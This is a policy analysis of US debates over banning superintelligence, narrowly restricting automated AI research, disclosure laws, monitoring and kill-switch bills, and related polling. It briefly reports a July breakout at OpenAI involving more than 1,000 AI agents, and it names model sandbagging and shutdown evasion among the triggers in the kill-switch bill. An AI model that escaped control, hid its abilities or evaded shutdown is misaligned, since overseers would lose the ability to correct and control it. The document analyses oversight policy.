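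This reasoning points to a real gap in narrow rules. Under a nine-month wait before models can assist research, human researchers could still improve algorithms and companies could still build larger clusters. But most supporters of the wait want to slow AI development at its most dangerous stage, which a rule can do without blocking every route to more capable AI. The treaty, by contrast, is meant to prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades, and a single gap could defeat it.

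The treaty's breadth is also its main political problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with modest measures for transparency and confidence-building between countries.

### Why ask for something that cannot pass yet?

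One reason to seek a broad ban is that a simple demand can mobilise people. Few voters will march for a 60-day interval between training a model and using it in research, but most can understand a demand not to build machines that nobody can control. In the 1980s, the nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and about a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year, but the freeze never became law.

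Sanders is trying to build this kind of pressure. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives in Congress want potential Democratic presidential candidates to prioritize the issue, and quotes Sanders saying that candidates must "start talking about it now". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), even if the bill fails, it shows that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

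Advocates also expect a crisis to change what is politically possible. In 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on the drug industry was stalled until the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. The law left out Kefauver's main proposals to lower drug prices, which had little to do with the scandal. An AI disaster might similarly help pass only the parts of a prepared bill that would have prevented it.

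The sponsors of the superintelligence ban already use recent accidents to argue for it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they cite the July breakout at OpenAI and say that more than 1,000 AI agents took part and that the company needed nearly two weeks to discover it. They also quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate. This lets the sponsors present their pause as holding companies to their word, which makes it sound less radical.

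The most direct argument against narrow rules is that a small win may use up the pressure for a larger one. Some experimental evidence from climate policy supports this. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a much weaker measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. They suggested that the weaker measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. If AI policy works the same way, legislators who pass a narrow rule may feel that they have dealt with superintelligence.

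However, the effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Sponsors of a narrow AI rule could likewise present it as a first step. The experiments also measured people's opinions, while a law creates officials, inspectors and habits of compliance that could make a later, stricter law easier to pass. Advocates of broad restrictions are right that a narrow win can breed complacency, but whether it does depends partly on what its supporters say it will achieve.

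### The damage from a failed moratorium

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that pause campaigns will set back AI safety even by their own standards. In *Press Play To Continue*, a response to the data-centre bill, he starts with the bill's coalition. The pause appeals to the populist left and right, whose past joint causes, such as caps on credit-card interest, have rarely become law. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Leicht thinks this coalition is unlikely to get them because moderates distrust ideas that come from both extremes.

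Leicht worries more about partial success. A pause needs an enforceable international treaty, because otherwise chips, money and researchers will move to countries without a pause. Treaties take years, while politicians want results before the next election. He therefore expects a winning coalition to pass the domestic ban, promise to negotiate a treaty later and leave AI development to continue outside the democracies. He thinks such a partial pause could be worse than none, whereas partial success in climate policy usually still reduces emissions.

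Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The disagreement is about whether a treaty is achievable. Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that countries may have less reason to race than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Racing reduces the risk if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is waiting, so you have good reason to wait if the rival does.

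Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Either joint racing or joint restraint can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. But the example applies only if both governments believe in the danger, and President Trump speaks of superintelligence as a race to win. Carlsmith also warns that badly executed restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

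Leicht's last objection is that the pause is easy for moderates to condemn. A radical movement can help moderates on its own side by making their demands look reasonable, but he saw no moderates proposing a gentler pause. Within hours of the data-centre bill's introduction, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it with phrases like "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht feared that other politicians would denounce the pause to show they were not against technology, and that more careful safety work would suffer too.

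Events since then fit this prediction poorly. In September possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans, and by early December Congress had the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues described. The moratorium evidently did not keep politicians away from the subject. It may not have helped either, since accidents at AI companies and warnings from their chief executives are more obvious causes of this activity. Leicht's fear could still come true if a pause reached a vote and lost badly.

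Supporters of a broad ban can struggle to keep even sympathetic allies. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so he does not oppose strong limits. Casar replies to those who prefer gentler methods that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it supports a binding narrow rule as much as a broad ban.

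### Would a narrow ban avoid the legal problems?

Opponents would almost certainly challenge a moratorium in court. After the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* pointed out that no federal or state agency had clear authority to impose one. An act of Congress would provide that authority, and the Sanders-Casar bill would create a department for the purpose. A narrow ban would also need a statute.

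Brookings adds that Congress's power to regulate commerce has limits. AI training probably falls well within them, because it is commercial activity on an enormous scale and the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could ban even marijuana that patients grew for their own use. Narrow and broad laws would rely on the same power, so a narrow law has little advantage on this point.

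A waiting period should help more with free speech objections. Brookings sees a good but untested argument that the First Amendment lets companies train models on data they have lawfully obtained. A waiting period would still let companies train on whatever they liked, so it would be easier to defend than a halt to training. Of these measures, the treaty's ban on research would be the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

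A narrow rule would also avoid most disputes over property. If the Sanders moratorium became law, companies with half-built data centres might demand compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but the Sanders moratorium has no end date.

A narrow ban may be less clear than a broad one. A criminal law has to tell people what it forbids, and *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction doesn't do this. The essay recommends precise thresholds, as in nuclear treaties that banned concrete steps towards a weapon. The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence is similarly unclear, but its pause is not, because a company can estimate a model's training operations before training starts. A ban on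 automated AI development has no such simple measure, so a company would have to judge when its researchers' use of AI had become illegal, and prosecutors would have to prove that it had judged wrongly.

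## The case for disclosure and monitoring before any ban

A ban on automated AI development would be hard to enforce today, because few people outside the AI companies know how much of their research those companies have automated. Supporters of disclosure rules want companies to report this first, so that governments have some evidence when they decide whether to ban anything.

Disclosure requirements also have the best record of becoming law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and all three laws mainly require developers to publish information, report to the state or submit to audits. The governors of California and New York each turned down a stricter version first.

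### How three states settled on disclosure

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

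Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state reports of serious incidents and summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models used only inside the company. The law still singles out the biggest developers, those that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 applied to SB 53 too. The more important change was probably that SB 53 cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

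New York's experience was similar. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the sponsors agreed to remove the ban, adopt much of SB 53's language and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

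These two cases are unusually good evidence because in each state the same governor dealt with a prohibition and a disclosure rule on the same subject within about a year. But they do not show how a ban on automated AI development would have fared. Both prohibitions covered any sufficiently dangerous model, so they threatened the companies' main products, which a rule about research methods would not do.

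Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York has already opened registration for the companies its law will cover, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Duties besides a published safety framework |
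|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | January 2026 | Report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | January 2027 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

The laws were easier to pass partly because they require little. Several companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to require more. He also expects problems in Illinois, where AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, giving auditors who want the work a reason to be lenient. The Illinois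 law gives no state agency explicit power to write stricter standards.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the first laws have already led to stronger ones. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Within a year, California went from requiring companies to describe their own safety work to organising outside checks on it, though it has not yet moved on to prohibitions.

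The legislators who wrote the state laws do not think disclosure is enough. That same month, the lead sponsors from all three states issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe, and urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. But a private agreement carries legal risks. Later in September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

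### Monitoring and emergency powers in Congress

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the bill that most directly addresses automated AI development, would set up monitoring without banning anything. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes three main provisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can develop new models on their own. It could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Its tests of models before release would have to measure their ability to do AI research.

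These figures would help officials decide where a ban should begin, but the government might not get them from every developer. The bill works through the agreements companies sign when they let the government test their models, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the data requests as reaching only developers that take part. A company that declined to sign could keep its figures private. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would instead require companies to report on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate advanced AI research.

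Moran, a Texas Republican, also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would leave companies free to operate until an emergency. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible triggers include a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and fines could reach $20 million a day.

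The kill switch has attracted support that broader bills have not. The Alliance for Secure AI backs it, though the group's chief executive declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence. But officials can use this emergency power only after someone notices an emergency. In July, no official could have ordered a shutdown until OpenAI discovered the breakout. The power would work better if Congress also passed the monitoring and reporting bills.

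In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that a Republican objection also stopped a bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. These failures show that a narrow bill gets no special treatment, but since one objection is enough, they don't show how a majority would have voted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that shortly before Kennedy's attempt, senators were saying that none of three bills was moving: his, Sanders's superintelligence ban, and a safety bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley.

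### The price of a federal law

The most ambitious federal disclosure plan is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, which would receive $100 million a year. Bullock considers the draft much stronger than the state laws because federal officials could set a minimum quality for the published documents and revoke the licences of lenient auditors. However, he sees a serious gap in the draft because it does not clearly require a company to fix the problems an auditor finds.

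In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, written by a supporter, calls this a straightforward trade, since states could still regulate what happens after a company releases a model. Bullock thinks states would give up too much. The draft defines development broadly, and he expects courts to apply the limit to any state law that works mainly by changing how companies build models. He predicts it would override the three state disclosure laws and parts of several others, including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worries most about losing the stricter laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

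The Great American AI Act would almost certainly block state limits on automated AI development for three years. That includes the California bill to cap the computing power that companies spend on self-improvement, because the bill regulates only AI development. A disclosure law in this form would postpone narrow bans in the states, where they may have their best chance of passing. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft that would have overridden SB 53, a law the company had helped to pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic promised to revise that provision after AI safety advocates objected.

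Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full draft. On 23 July they turned its transparency and audit provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. The bill would also require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models used inside companies. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Eleven AI bills, possibly including the FRONTIER Act, cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

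By early December none of these monitoring, kill-switch or disclosure bills had become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. The Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the day that article appeared, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Republicans who opposed a statute could cite as an alternative.

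The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still act faster than Congress, partly because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. Obernolte needed months to find one Democrat willing to limit state laws, so the new majority will probably demand more in exchange for such limits. The federal record gives the case for disclosure only limited support, because mild bills attract sponsors from both parties but so far have not passed any more often than severe ones.

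### Setting a threshold before restricting anything

A government that monitors research still has to decide what to do with the results. In their August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues propose deciding this in advance. Officials would name the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm, then set a threshold for each. A company could continue its research unrestricted unless it crossed a threshold, in which case the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that activity.

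The company could use the resources to make existing AI more widely available, for example by running models for more customers or building new applications, or to work on making further automation safer. Fist and colleagues stress that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. They want to prevent jumps like Claude Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed governments in spring 2026, from happening every day.

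Fist and colleagues suggest that concrete thresholds could produce compromises between people who expect full automation soon and sceptics, who could agree to a threshold they think no company will reach. For example, officials could set the threshold at the point where AI designs and runs most of a company's experiments without human review. A ban that starts immediately would not reassure sceptics in this way unless it covered only things that companies cannot yet do.

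As with a ban on full automation, the politics would get harder later, when companies neared the threshold and had a strong incentive to dispute the measurements. Existing measurements already differ. In August, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had put AI progress on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. METR's November finding that AI help nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic strengthened the case for acceleration, but it covered only one company.

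The proposal also lacks a reliable way to get the information it needs. Fist and colleagues list figures that would show how far automation had gone, such as how often people review each type of task and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. Yet they advise against a law requiring companies to publish these figures, and would limit legal duties to safety practices and incidents. Instead, they would put CAISI staff inside the companies and raise CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year. This might work with willing companies, but a company that faces consequences for crossing a threshold has a reason to stop volunteering the figures that would show it had done so.

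### Is it too late to start with disclosure?

The strongest criticism of disclosure comes from Amodei, who helped to establish it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had supported all three state laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. Rules written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules, and it also "felt like all that was possible" politically. He argued that this evidence now existed, most clearly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, and that it was time "to go beyond transparency".

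He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He made this proposal five months before he proposed the speed limit on self-improvement, so by his own account the case for binding rules came before that specific limit.

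Amodei accepts the reasoning behind disclosure and says that its first stage is over. He is persuasive on cyberattacks, since models have broken into real companies' systems. The evidence on automated research is less direct. AI plainly does much more of the research work than it did a year ago, but it is still uncertain how much this speeds up progress and at what point it becomes dangerous. A legislator could reasonably support mandatory testing for hacking now and still want better measurements before banning a research practice.

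Those who want measurements first also point out that binding rules depend on measurement. Amodei's speed limit would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so somebody has to measure capabilities and decide what counts as significant. Bullock adds that a government cannot build this expertise in days or even months. When officials became alarmed about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, they resorted to export controls because they had no law designed for the purpose. Without preparation, governments may improvise a much broader rule instead of writing a careful one.

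But preparation takes time too. Illinois's first mandatory audits are due in 2028, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March of that year. If he is roughly right, a government that waits for several years of audit results will be regulating AI research that is already largely automated.

Some narrow rules also need less measurement than others. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait, for example, depends mainly on the date a model finished training. A legislature could adopt a rule like this while it collects the information needed for a better one. The need for measurement is therefore a good reason to pass monitoring laws soon, but a weaker reason to delay all other rules until those laws produce results.

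### Where the three positions disagree

Almost everyone in this debate wants AI companies to reveal more. They disagree about what else governments should attempt, and much of that disagreement depends on five questions of fact.

Advocates of a superintelligence ban believe that voters already want strong action and will respond to a simple demand, while advocates of narrow limits expect support to fall once people learn what they would have to give up. Voter support does not guarantee success in legislatures. The governors of California and New York signed disclosure laws after rejecting prohibitions, but a narrow ban on one research practice has not yet faced a comparable test.

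The positions also differ on durability. Supporters of disclosure expect modest laws to grow stronger as officials gain experience, while critics expect companies to comply only on paper or Congress to override the states. Supporters of a narrow ban still have to answer the selection objection, and a broad ban would immediately face determined opponents.

Lawmakers may not be able to define automated AI development precisely enough to forbid it. If they can't, a narrow ban might miss the dangerous work or cover ordinary programming, and both a disclosure rule and a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce. The proposals also differ in whom they affect. A waiting period would mainly burden a handful of very rich companies, whereas a halt to frontier training would also affect their customers, chipmakers and anyone who would have benefited from the next model. Disclosure burdens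 the companies least, which helps to explain both why disclosure laws have passed and why many of their supporters now want more.

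## What voters support when offered narrow and broad limits

Most Americans support narrow AI bans, broad AI bans and mandatory safety standards when pollsters ask about each separately. When they have to choose between standards and a broad ban, they choose standards by a wide margin. These results don't show whether narrowing a ban increases support for it, because pollsters have rarely compared bans of different breadth. No published poll appears to have asked about a ban on self-improving AI alone.

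### Standards against a ban

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute is a non-profit that promotes government action on AI risks. It used online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points.

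The central questions made people choose between two policies. A ban would make it illegal to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until further research proved them safe. Safety standards would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protections against helping to make bioweapons and against evading human control. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity. The survey also asked about data centres in the respondent's own community.

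| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Standards or temporary ban | Standards, 66% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | No data centres, 57% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | Data centres with rules, 47% to 38% |

Voters as a group therefore ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Similar shares of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (69%) preferred standards to a ban, but more Democrats (73%) than Republicans (56%) preferred a ban to no regulation.

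The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. This is plausible, but the wording favoured standards because it described models with working protections against loss of control, and the main argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to build them. The institute's report says its forced-choice questions pair each option with its strongest objection, but the full questionnaire, the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), contains no objections to either option in these three questions.

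Standards also differ from a narrow ban because they would let companies build whatever they liked, including AI that designs its own successors, as long as the required protections were in place. The survey shows that voters prefer regulating advanced AI to prohibiting it, but not whether they would prefer a narrow ban to a broad one.

### What a forced choice reveals

People asked whether they support a proposal compare it with what they imagine would happen otherwise, which is often nothing. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least can honestly say they support a ban. A forced choice between a ban and standards shows that the same person prefers standards. In the June survey, the ban did 42 points worse against standards than against no regulation.

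On a separate question in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of the sample agreed with this statement and also chose standards over a ban. These answers can be consistent, because the ban would apply to anything more powerful than today's models, and a person can think that companies should wait without wanting to make it a crime to go ahead. A campaigner who quoted the 82% as support for a moratorium would therefore be exaggerating.

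Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, conducted the best-known poll on the Sanders-Casar proposal, surveying more than 1,300 likely voters the week after the announcement. According to Common Dreams, it asked about a plan to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently, and 68% supported the plan while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The overall 68% is close to the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation in June, and it probably measures much the same thing, since respondents did not have a milder bill to choose instead.

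Separate questions can also produce majorities for policies that are hard to combine. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe and 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both policies, which a government could not carry out at the same time. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, had called for a pause in 2023.

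Some respondents may have agreed with whatever they read, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. It inflates support for any proposal that a pollster presents without an alternative. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report on that survey, groups respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among those who knew least, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

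But people do not always choose the mildest option when they can pick only one. In the same survey, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should wait until they had proved it safe and controllable. 57% said the same about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. People were somewhat more willing to forbid the more extreme technology, so a ban on superintelligence may be easier to defend than the ban in the June survey, which would have stopped any improvement on current models.

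Pollsters with no stake in AI policy have found the most support for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, adults chose among four views on what AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

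Support is weakest for the broadest possible ban. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 adults, 17.7% of whom selected a ban on using AI at all from a list of policies. About twice as many selected removing tax breaks for data centres.

### How narrow bans compare

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested support for two narrow bans in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Before asking 1,202 adults for their views, it gave them a briefing and the best arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Eighty per cent favoured prohibiting deepfakes in political campaign advertisements, such as those that show an opponent saying something they never said. Seventy-four per cent wanted the United States to work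 towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency.

The weapons result is especially useful because the respondents had considered a ban's possible drawbacks. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies might use such weapons while America held back. More people, 74% to 81%, found the arguments in favour convincing, and the parties barely differed. The programme's earlier *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found higher support, at 81%, but it covered registered voters instead of all adults.

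These bans were about as popular as the milder measures in the Maryland survey, where 79% supported requiring tests before companies put decision-making AI into use, 78% supported government audits, and 74% supported making companies disclose how they trained such systems if the government asked. Voters who accept the need for government action do not seem to object more to a ban than to milder rules, provided the ban covers something they already consider harmful.

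The closest question on self-improvement appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters. Seventy-six per cent agreed that developers must not design AI able to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction", and 6% disagreed. A separate principle would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with that principle and 9% disagreed. The gap in strong agreement was larger, with 62% strongly supporting the ban on the listed abilities and 45% the superintelligence ban.

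Support for narrow bans in these single questions is somewhat higher than support for broad ones:

| Proposal | Sponsor and date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | University of Maryland, 2025 | 80% |
| Forbid designing AI to self-replicate, self-improve, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | 76% |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | University of Maryland, 2025 | 74% |
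| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | 69% |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence permanently | Data for Progress, 2026 | 68% |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |

Support averages about 77% for the three narrower proposals and 67% for the three broader ones. This suggests that narrow proposals have a modest advantage, but the questions also differ in subject, date and sample, and only the Maryland respondents heard arguments on both sides. Deepfakes and killer robots are also easy to dislike, so people may object to them more than to advanced AI in general. An equally narrow ban on something people found useful or obscure might get less support.

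### No direct test of a ban on self-improving AI

The February question is a poor substitute for a poll on automated AI development because it bundles four abilities. A respondent who had never heard of self-improvement could agree because they did not want AI to control nuclear weapons. The wording also concerns what an AI system can do autonomously, so it does not clearly cover the more common practice of researchers using one model to help build the next, which Amodei's speed limit would delay.

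The public also does not seem to find self-improvement unusually frightening. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 59% said "systems improving without human permission" was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. This was the lowest figure among the six risks, slightly below mass unemployment at 61%, though all six were within five points of each other. People who knew more about AI were more concerned, with 69% of the best-informed group considering self-improvement a good reason to hold back, compared with 49% of the least-informed. Supporters of a narrow ban on self-improvement might therefore gain votes by explaining the danger, but they would need to explain more than opponents of deepfakes would.

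*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, their support for banning smarter-than-human AI, banning data centres large enough to train it, and banning the development of sentient AI. These bans differ in scope, but the researchers averaged the answers into one measure of support instead of comparing them, because they were studying what makes people favour strict policies in general.

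Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method better suited to the question, a conjoint experiment. People chose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Across 14,239 people in seven countries, policies that prioritised safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that prioritised innovation. Whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, mattered about a quarter as much. However, the experiment did not vary how much AI activity a policy would forbid.

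A researcher could fairly easily compare support for narrow and broad bans in a single experiment. Some respondents would see a ban on AI building its successors without human approval, and others would see a halt to all frontier development. Both groups would get the same alternative, such as mandatory testing, and an equally frank account of the drawbacks. Without such an experiment, the claim that narrow bans are more popular depends on comparing questions that pollsters designed for other purposes.

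### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Restricting data centres is one kind of broad limit, and on 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to do so, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reported that the restrictions won almost everywhere. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

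That voters passed measures this broad suggests their support isn't limited to carefully targeted AI rules, but they also had other concerns. Opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a national Quinnipiac University survey from March in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opposed, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

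A local ban also barely reduces voters' own access to AI. Residents of a town that refuses a data centre can still use ChatGPT, because it runs on computers elsewhere. The town gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but it avoids the noise and the pressure on its power supply and keeps nearly all the benefits of AI. A national moratorium would eventually affect AI services themselves. The November results are therefore strong evidence that people will block AI projects that burden their neighbourhood, but much weaker evidence that they would halt AI development.

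Campaigners are more likely to seek a vote in towns where residents are already angry about a particular project, so the nearly unanimous results probably overstate how one-sided the vote would be in a typical town.

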